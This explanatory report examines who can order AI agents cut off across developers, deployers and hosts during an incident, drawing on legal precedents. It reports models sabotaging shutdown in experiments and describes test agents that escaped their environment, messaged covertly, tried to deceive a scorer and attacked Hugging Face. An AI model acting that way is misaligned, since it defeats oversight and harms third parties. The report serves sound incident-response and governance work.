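# Who can order AI agents stopped across several platforms during an incident

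## What a quarantine order is and who controls what it must stop

An AI agent is an AI model run by a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and other software. Unlike a chatbot that only writes replies, an agent can send an email, place an order or change a file itself. An agent's parts often belong to several firms. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts the agent to work, and the host owns the servers on which the program or the model runs. When these are different firms, stopping a harmful agent is a cross-platform task that requires action by two or more companies that do not control each other's systems.

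A quarantine order is a binding instruction to cut named agents off from models, accounts, tools or servers while responders handle an incident. It differs from a request, which a company may decline, and from a permanent ban or a product recall. It also differs from an instruction to switch off a model or cloud service for all users, because it applies only to the named agents.

The usual term, "kill switch", conflates the technical ability to stop an agent, a company's duty to stop it, and an authority's power to order the stop. Any of these can exist without the others. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, gives the example of the EU's AI Act in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Under the Act, he writes, providers of high-risk AI systems must build in a stop function, and deployers must suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority may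 operate the stop function. The same separation exists in older industries. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a chemical plant cannot close the plant, even though it has shutdown valves; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order.

### The six control points

A control point is a place where someone can interrupt a running agent. There are several, partly because the model is separate from the program around it. For example, when a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request to send one, and the program that has access to the email account sends the email.

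This division matters for the worry that a capable agent will resist being switched off. In experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The dilemmas were stylised, and nobody knows how often models behave this way in ordinary use. But a model's output has no effect until the program executes it, and the program is conventional software. Revoking the program's credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot reach the controls.

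Perez identifies six control points, set out below with the parties that typically hold them.

| Control point | Who usually controls it | What continues after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The company that provides the model | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Tool interfaces | The deployer | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
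| The program's server | The deployer or its cloud host | The model, which still answers other callers; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The company that provides the model | The program, with its earlier tool calls under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern their acquisition and not their operation |
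| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Anything running at another site, and every effect outside the building |

Suppose a retailer's agent begins to pay forged invoices. The model's developer can stop the model, but the agent's program may still submit payments the model has already requested. The retailer can disconnect the agent from its bank, but the program may then try a second payment service. The cloud host can shut down the server, but the program can restart on another one. To stop the payments, a responder will probably need at least two of these firms to act at about the same time, and the firms may never have dealt with one another.

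Cutting in the wrong place can also stop too much. The servers that answer one agent's requests to a model commonly answer other customers' requests too. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that requests from separate agents can run in one batch on the same hardware. A cut at that hardware would stop all of them.

The processors offer little to a responder today. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated such controls low in readiness, their grade for ideas that lack even a functional prototype. They saw no technological hurdle to restricting a whole data centre. But they were studying a coordinated worldwide halt to dangerous AI work, and a tool made for that may be far too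 coarse to single out one agent among a host's customers. Cutting the electricity is coarser still, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards.

Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had been communicating through a shared repository of software components, a control point that is not among his six.

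Cutting the agent off at any of these points does not undo what it has already done. Once a payment has reached another bank, it no longer depends on the agent, the model or the retailer's server. The same is true of a message in somebody's inbox or a changed entry in a supplier's database. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent may also continue after the agent has stopped. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", mechanisms that would void or reverse an agent's actions. Perez would have the law require a delay before certain actions become final, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement. Somebody has to build either of these before the incident, and an order issued during it can only limit further damage.

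The sequence in which companies cut off an agent also matters. Perez compares an agent with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the chemical release that operators wanted to prevent. An agent stopped halfway through moving records could leave them split between two systems. An order that only requires companies to stop the agent therefore leaves much undecided, including what each company should preserve and which should act first.

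### Perez's four questions

Perez asks four questions of any stopping power:

- What is it possible to stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what collateral harm?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and how can others contest the decision?
- What evidence is enough to justify the stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists?

An escalator is simple to stop in an emergency. The red button stops the whole machine, anyone present may press it, and anyone can see the danger without expertise. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died.

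Quarantine is harder with AI agents because the developer, deployer and host each control only some of the means of stopping them, and each stop covers only part of the system. The evidence for an order often comes from the company whose product is in question, and a capable agent may be able to alter the records used to make the decision.

The last two questions are distinct, though easy to confuse. In the invoice example, the bank may have excellent evidence that the payments are fraudulent without any rule obliging the developer or the cloud host to act on it. Perez finds this gap in current AI law, under which a deployer may have to suspend its own use of a system and notify others because of what it learns, but has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

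### What the incident record shows

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and what is missing when nobody does. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, and he set aside 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 independently. Perez resolved their disagreements through a procedure he had fixed in advance, which included his own rulings on hard cases. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

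In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Among the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered the stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

Perez then asked what could have happened in the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technical means or the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

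| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, authority was missing in 5 cases and technical capacity in 30, a pattern similar to that for physical harm.

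The 80% is not a rate for AI systems in general, because the database records reported failures, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. The incidents were also difficult to code, and the two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 deliberately hard cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

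Roughly half of the cases classed as missing authority depend on a coding convention. The coding rules automatically put harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, in that category, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the category's 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that such content is hard to screen in advance would count many of these cases as technical.

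The figure on autonomous systems is the least informative one for quarantine orders, although it seems the most relevant. Of the 30 cases with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only six involved software agents. In one case that Perez describes, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the gap was the lack of a system that could recognise the danger in time. Six cases cannot show that software agents running on commercial servers are technically hard to stop, and Perez's account of the program as conventional software suggests that many are not. The study does support his more general point that a means of stopping a system is separate from the authority to use it, and that either can be absent.

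### Naming the target

The recipient of an order can limit its response to the target only if it can tell the target from everything else. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A quarantine order against one agent would raise the same problem at any host that could not distinguish that agent from others.

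Ordinary identifiers do not reliably single out one agent across platforms. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that an API token, the key a program presents to an online service, typically identifies a user or a device and does not carry over from one service to the next. A user account does not distinguish between two agents working for the same customer. An attacker can copy the name that a system gives when it makes a request.

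Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each *instance*, roughly a single running copy of a system with its own user and history. In their 2025 paper, they compare it to the number that an operating system assigns to each running program. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the deployer's name, safety certificates or earlier incidents. It could also link an agent to any agents it creates. This link would matter a great deal in an incident, because an order naming only the original agent could leave the agents it created running.

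The 2025 paper adds "identity binding" and "agent channels", both of which a responder could use. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, so the responder knows whom to contact. Agent channels keep agents' traffic apart from human traffic, so an online service could close one channel without locking out its human customers.

An ID is useful only if it is genuine. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks in the 2024 paper: altering an ID in transit, forging one, and attaching a real ID to a different agent. The third could lead a host to cut off the wrong agent. The recipient also has to know that the order is genuine. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. He concludes that a check independent of the agent must establish who is giving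 the order and on what authority.

Little of this is in general use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles and lists intervention against a malfunctioning system as one of its purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the United States has no federal law on the subject, and no technical standard covers an agent's delegated authority from start to finish.

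The hardest case is an agent that somebody runs on their own machines. A commercial platform can issue IDs to the agents it hosts, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer and that no participant can compel them to carry an ID. Such an agent can present itself as a different agent in its next interaction. An order against it would have to name a resource it uses, such as its server, the account it pays from or the model it calls, and would also cut off everything else that depends on that resource.

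## What companies can stop alone and by agreement

A company needs no order to cut off an agent that uses its systems. A server's owner may switch the server off, and a company that runs a model may refuse requests to it. The usual obstacle is the provider's contract with a paying customer, which the provider could breach by ending the service without a good reason. Providers therefore reserve a right to suspend service in their terms.

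### Suspension clauses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover customers' use of its API keys. According to a copy of the suspension clause on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", or that the customer or one of its users is breaking the usage rules. It may also suspend when the law prohibits the service, when the cost of providing it would rise materially, or when a supplier cuts Anthropic off.

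OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals who use ChatGPT and its other consumer services. The version for countries outside Europe, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in March, lets OpenAI suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Hosts have similar rights. The customer agreement of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud host, has long allowed it to suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to its services or to a third party.

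The differences in wording matter when the victim is not a party to the contract. The retailer's agent that pays forged invoices threatens the retailer's money and perhaps its bank, but not Anthropic's services, so Anthropic would have to rely on a breach of the usage rules to stop it. A breach is easy to show if the retailer is committing fraud, but if a criminal has hijacked an honest retailer's agent, the retailer could argue that it has broken no rules. OpenAI's phrase "anyone else" avoids this argument, but it comes from the consumer terms. A retailer that builds an agent on OpenAI's models would normally be covered by a separate business agreement, in which OpenAI grants "a non-exclusive right to access and use the Services".

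All of these clauses let the provider suspend a customer, but none of the quoted wording requires it to or sets a deadline. A bank losing money to an agent cannot enforce a contract between the agent's owner and a model provider. The clauses also apply to all of the customer's access, so a suspension may stop every agent the customer runs.

Anthropic's clause disclaims liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, which removes one reason to hesitate before suspending. The clause also allows a supplier's cutoff to reach Anthropic's customers. If a cloud host stopped serving Anthropic, Anthropic could suspend the customers who depended on that host, including those with no connection to the incident.

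A developer has much less power over an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download and run. The developer may have a licence to enforce, but it can't stop the model by closing an account or switching off a server. Only the company or person running the model, or a host whose machines they rent, can stop it.

### Where a company's authority ends

Owning its own systems and having contracts with customers give a company no right over a third company's machines. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it has no exception for a victim who breaks into another machine to end an attack. A company under attack may block traffic, cancel credentials and disconnect its own servers, but it has to ask others for anything beyond that.

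Even collecting evidence can bring a responder close to this limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents launched an attack on Hugging Face from an outside machine. During what Hugging Face calls its "counter-intervention", its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The summary does not mention whether anyone had given them permission. Copying logs is less intrusive than shutting a machine down, but doing it without the owner's consent could raise the same legal question.

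### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages that OpenAI never meant them to. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could deceive it.

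The table shows who noticed what, and when. Most entries come from OpenAI's August technical report, but the time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about agents in the test; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software repository, and takes it offline |
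| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server first discloses internal data to the agents |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents take their last recorded action in the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
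| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face needed nobody's authority to defend itself. By the time it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the weaknesses that let the attackers in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity. The team could do this without knowing whose agents were attacking, which is an advantage of defending one's own systems. A quarantine order has to name a target, and nobody could have named this one until a week after the attack had ended.

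The defence still took about 57 hours, from the first disclosure of internal data to the agents' last recorded action, which came after the security team had cut network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's digest of the reconstruction, reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected them during the attack. Lack of authority does not explain the delay.

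It is a little uncertain how much of the stop was due to Hugging Face. METR found that a large share of two batches of agents ended their runs early on 12 July, more than a day before the last action, and could not establish why. Some of these agents may have stopped for reasons unrelated to anything Hugging Face did.

Hugging Face could not stop the attack at its source. OpenAI began to halt the test runs six days and three hours after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. In the meantime, agents were still working inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained control of parts of its computing infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whether the model was a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one running on private machines. It could have called the developer of a commercial model if it had worked out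 which company that was, but there might have been no developer to call about an open-weight model.

The two companies found the connection more or less by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an internal OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but as supplier and customer. If they had compared technical evidence then, they might have found the link three days sooner.

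OpenAI's record gives more reason to worry about leaving companies to stop agents themselves. It owned the models, ran the test and controlled the servers the agents worked on, so it already had every power a quarantine order could have given it. The on-call staff who looked into the 27 June alert had linked the activity to the test and knew that the agents were passing messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of those messages after the July outage either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

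OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, meaning who in the company may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. A company can evidently own all the control points and still be unsure which employees should use them.

Once OpenAI acted, it could do much more than any outsider. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also temporarily blocked all outbound network access for research workloads of this kind. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the whole family of internal research models was shut down, but it then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI had overlooked this version during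 the largest security response in its history, so if an order says only "stop the model", someone will need to check that every copy has stopped.

Other companies also controlled services used in the attack. The agents had used one account on each of four other services. They used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud host, and launched the attack from it. Modal said that its platform and the isolation between its customers had not been compromised. Cutting off the whole operation on 12 July would have required OpenAI, either Modal or its customer, the operator of the storage account and Hugging Face to act together. OpenAI notified the owners of the other services directly, but only after its own investigation had found them.

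The model providers' power to refuse service also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The digest by noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. Such access would help most if companies arranged it before an incident.

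### What industry bodies can require

Some of the companies that would have to cooperate in an incident already meet in industry bodies, and the Frontier Model Forum is the obvious one to coordinate developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities.

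An arrangement like this could help a developer recognise that a problem at another company involves its own model. But the members announced only an agreement to exchange information. It does not authorise the Forum to order a member to suspend a model or close an account, and it sets no response time for an incident in progress. The six members also did not include Hugging Face, the company that most needed information in July 2026. OpenAI's account of its response lists lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies among those it worked with, but not the Forum.

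The bodies that maintain agent protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages, are closer to the point where an agent connects to other companies' systems. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source software. The Linux Foundation also hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents give each other tasks.

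Both protocols include a message for cancelling work. Under Agent2Agent, one agent can ask another to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee success, since the task may have finished or may not allow cancellation at that stage. The Model Context Protocol has a similar cancellation notice for requests already under way. These messages pass between parties that are already connected, so they do not allow the Linux Foundation or an outside responder to disconnect an agent.

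Companies can also use an open protocol without joining the body that maintains it. The Model Context Protocol specification says that developers should obtain users' consent before calling a tool, but also that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. A maintainer can change the next version of the rules, but it cannot make thousands of independent operators install that version during an emergency, let alone cut off a named agent.

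So neither the Forum's agreement nor these two protocols is a binding incident procedure. The gap also exists outside industry. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven have binding stopping requirements and that none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop.

### Conficker and the terrorist-content protocol

Companies have acted jointly before, and one of the best-known cases, the response to the Conficker worm, began without any rules. Conficker spread among Windows computers from November 2008. Each infected computer generated a list of internet domain names every day, 250 in the early versions, and checked those addresses for instructions. The worm's author could take command of the machines by registering just one of the names.

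Researchers worked out how Conficker generated its list of domain names, so they could calculate the addresses in advance. Microsoft, security companies, domain registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system, began to register or block the names before the worm's author could use them. This coalition became the Conficker Working Group. In April 2009, a new version of the worm began to generate 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com and the national ones. The group had to persuade registries around the world to help because it had no power to compel them.

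Most did help. According to the Working Group's 2011 report, *Lessons Learned*, the group's main success was that the malware's author never gained control of the full network of infected machines. Its main failure was that millions of computers remained infected, because the group could not clean machines that belonged to other people. The later version of the malware could also pass updates directly between infected computers, without using the blocked addresses.

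The case is an encouraging example of voluntary cooperation, but the conditions were unusually good. The defenders knew in advance which addresses the worm would try, and a limited number of registries controlled them. An agent that has lost its server can rent another from any host that accepts its payment, and defenders can't calculate in advance which one it will choose. The coalition also took weeks to assemble, and registries needed to know that emergency blocking would not breach their agreements with ICANN. In 2009 ICANN created an expedited procedure for registries to request a contractual waiver, and a similar procedure would be useful to a host that fears a customer's lawsuit.

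The Content Incident Protocol of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has a more formal trigger. It applies when an attacker's own footage of a killing or attempted killing spreads on members' platforms. GIFCT, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, developed the protocol after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. Under the protocol, GIFCT alerts its members and shares hashes, which are digital fingerprints that platforms can use to find copies of a video. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove the copies.

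GIFCT activated the protocol after a gunman livestreamed the killing of ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. Twitch said it removed the livestream less than two minutes after the violence began, but a copy on the video site Streamable received more than three million views before the site took it down. Sharing fingerprints helped willing companies search faster, but it didn't oblige any others to search.

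The protocol also depends on companies being able to recognise the target. A copied video stays much the same as it moves between platforms, but an agent has no such stable fingerprint, so members would need to agree on identifiers before they could circulate similarly useful warnings. They would also have to check the warnings, because mistakenly stopping an agent, such as one that handles a hospital's scheduling, could do more harm than mistakenly removing a video.

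### Certificate deadlines and the DigiCert order

The rules for website certificates come much closer to imposing a duty. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website and encrypt the connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. They and browser makers form the CA/Browser Forum, which writes common requirements for certificates that browsers will trust.

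Under those requirements, a certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the most serious cases. These include when the private key is stolen, which would let a criminal impersonate the website, and when the authority finds it cannot rely on its check of who controls the domain. For other listed problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate, the authority should revoke it within 24 hours and must do so within five days.

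The Forum cannot fine anyone, but its deadlines have force because each browser maker decides which certificate authorities to trust, and a company that sells certificates can hardly stay in business if Chrome stops trusting them. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after what Google described as a pattern of compliance failures.

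A month later, the deadlines came before a court. DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had found a fault in one of its methods for checking who controlled a domain. Customers had to add a random value to the domain's records, and in some cases DigiCert had left out the underscore that the rules require before the value. Under those rules, even this small omission invalidated the check. On 29 July 2024, DigiCert told 6,807 customers that it would revoke 83,267 certificates within 24 hours.

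Alegeus, which provides software for health benefit accounts, said it could not replace its certificates in time without disrupting its service. It sued DigiCert in federal court in Utah. On 30 July the judge granted a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days. DigiCert gave some other customers with critical systems until 3 August.

A private rule had set a 24-hour deadline for revocation, and before it passed a customer won a seven-day delay in court. The customer won even though the rules require buyers of a certificate to accept that the authority may revoke it. A company that suspends an agent under its terms of service could face a similar court order, and an industry agreement would not prevent one. The company would probably have a stronger case than DigiCert, though, if the agent were emptying bank accounts. The missing underscore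 in DigiCert's case had harmed nobody, so the court had much more reason to worry about the effects of revocation than about the effects of waiting.

AI agents have no equivalent of the browser makers. A few large hosts or model providers might take on this role if they required every business that connects an agent to maintain an emergency contact and act on verified reports within a fixed time. They could disconnect businesses that did not comply. But no single company controls every part of a cross-platform agent, whereas a certificate authority revokes certificates it issued itself.

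### Speed against self-interest

The case for leaving the first response to companies is mostly practical. Hugging Face could read its own logs, find the stolen credentials and disconnect its own machines without explaining its systems to an official. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after it received the alert of 19 July. An agency that had to find the right company, understand the test and draft an order would have struggled to act even that quickly.

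But a company has a stake in the decision. A developer that stops its own agent may lose a test, a customer or a launch date, and it may have to admit a failure in public. In July, the people judging the evidence worked for OpenAI, which wanted the results, though the record does not show that staff let the run continue for commercial reasons. A company may also be too quick to stop someone else's agent. Anthropic's suspension clause lists increases in its costs alongside attacks on its services, and a provider that competes with its own customers might be tempted to treat a harmless rival as a risk.

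Competition law applies when companies agree to act together. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their statement covered only information sharing. If rival developers agreed to stop serving a named customer, the customer could call it a group boycott, which US antitrust law can prohibit. A short cutoff limited to the agents in an incident, with reasons recorded at the time, should be defensible. Even so, a company lawyer who hears of the plan ten minutes beforehand may advise that each company decide for itself, and the companies would then not cut off the agents at the same time.

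No agreement binds a company that has not signed it, or a person running an open-weight model at home. The problem is worse across borders. Schneier expects that if the agents at Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company's model, the result would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face would still have had the same power over its own servers, but an American industry body would have had no power over the agents' source.

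Outside review of a company's decision also depends largely on the company. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research in and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. The two groups took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. Its own investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit, so they did not assess whether it should have stopped the run in June. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers and that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

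METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would serve the public and other developers, but they would do little for an honest retailer that has been suspended by its provider by mistake and, under terms like Anthropic's, must bear its own losses.

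## What cybersecurity agencies can order

Companies that cannot arrange a joint cutoff themselves would naturally turn to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response. Most CERTs, however, have no authority over anyone's machines. EU law calls them computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a worm had spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. It had experts and a telephone hotline, but it could not order anyone to act.

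### What a CERT does in an incident

Suppose the bank in the invoice example reports the retailer's agent to a national CERT. The CERT checks that the report is genuine, works out which companies own the systems involved, and contacts their security staff. It sends each company the evidence it needs, such as a server address for the host and an account name for the model's developer. It may also propose a time for them all to act. Each company then decides for itself, under its own contracts, whether to cut the agent off.

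Coordination and advice can work well, even on a large scale. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's web servers, released fixes for two critical flaws. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI said it had spent the previous two months helping to coordinate the response, preparing protections with PHP's maintainers, security companies and government agencies. On the day of the release, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU institutions, advised organisations that could not install the fixes immediately to consider isolating the affected applications.

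Attackers moved quickly too. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours, its chief executive said in ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. A team that can only advise depends on people reading its advice and acting on it within those two hours.

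### Tasks and powers under NIS2

NIS2 is a European Union cybersecurity directive that each member state writes into its own law (European Union, 2022). Article 11 lists the tasks of computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). They monitor threats, send out warnings, analyse forensic data and help companies deal with incidents. They may scan a company's public-facing systems for weaknesses if the scan is non-intrusive and does not disrupt the service. Nothing on the list allows a CSIRT to order a company to disconnect anything.

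That power belongs to each country's "competent authority", the supervisor that checks whether companies comply with the directive. It is strongest over "essential entities", broadly large companies in sectors such as energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 32, the supervisor must be able to give them binding instructions, including on "measures necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", and set a deadline.

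Before issuing an instruction, the supervisor must tell the company its preliminary findings and normally give it reasonable time to reply. The supervisor may skip the wait if it would impede immediate action against an incident, but must still give the company detailed reasons. If the company ignores the instruction, the supervisor can set a further deadline and then suspend the company's authorisation for the service, or ask a court to do so. The company has a right to an effective remedy against a suspension.

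In principle, a supervisor could use this power to issue a quarantine order. If an agent were breaking into hospitals from a large cloud host, the supervisor could instruct the host to cut the agent off the same afternoon. But the power exists to enforce the directive's obligations, so a host that had met all its own security duties could argue that a customer's agent gave the supervisor no grounds to instruct it. An agent that pays forged invoices through a valid account might not cause an "incident" at all, because NIS2 defines one as an event that compromises data or the services that computer systems provide.

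Supervision is also national. A cloud provider generally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment, so two hosts in the same incident may answer to different authorities. One authority can ask another for help, but a responder would then have to wait for both agencies as well as both companies.

The directive's register of providers may be more useful in the first hour. Cloud hosts and data centres must give their national authority up-to-date telephone numbers and the ranges of internet addresses they use. A responder who knows only the address an agent is connecting from could use the register to find which host to call.

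### CISA's emergency directives

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give orders only about the federal government's systems. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, may issue an emergency directive to the head of a federal agency, but military and intelligence systems are exempt. The enacting text in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, requires a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that represents a substantial threat to an agency's information security. Reasonable suspicion is a low enough standard to use in the first hours of an incident, when the facts are still unclear.

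CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on 25 February 2026 because attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco equipment that links an organisation's networks. Agencies had until 11:59 p.m. the next day to send CISA an inventory of the equipment and until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install Cisco's fixes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). Two weeks later, CISA (2026) required further actions.

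An earlier directive, *ED 25-03* (CISA, 2025), came closer to a quarantine. Issued on 25 September 2025, it gave agencies until the end of the next day to hand over memory files from certain Cisco firewalls. It also required them to disconnect devices that Cisco no longer supported.

A day or two is slow for stopping an agent, even if it is quick for a large bureaucracy. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a standing order CISA issued in 2026, gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. CISA's Chris Butera, quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence and communications professionals, said CISA decided against 24 hours because it wanted a deadline agencies could meet. But finding and patching every copy of a program takes much longer than revoking one agent's credentials, so a directive against a single agent could reasonably set a deadline of minutes.

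The power does not cover private platforms because the statute lets the Secretary act only to protect an agency's information, the systems that hold it, or systems run on the agency's behalf, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. A directive can therefore affect a commercial cloud host only through its government business. On the evening of 25 February, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider in its marketplace a message that began "This is a real emergency" (*Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems*, 2026). If the same host also ran the retailer's agent, CISA could not order it to do anything to that agent.

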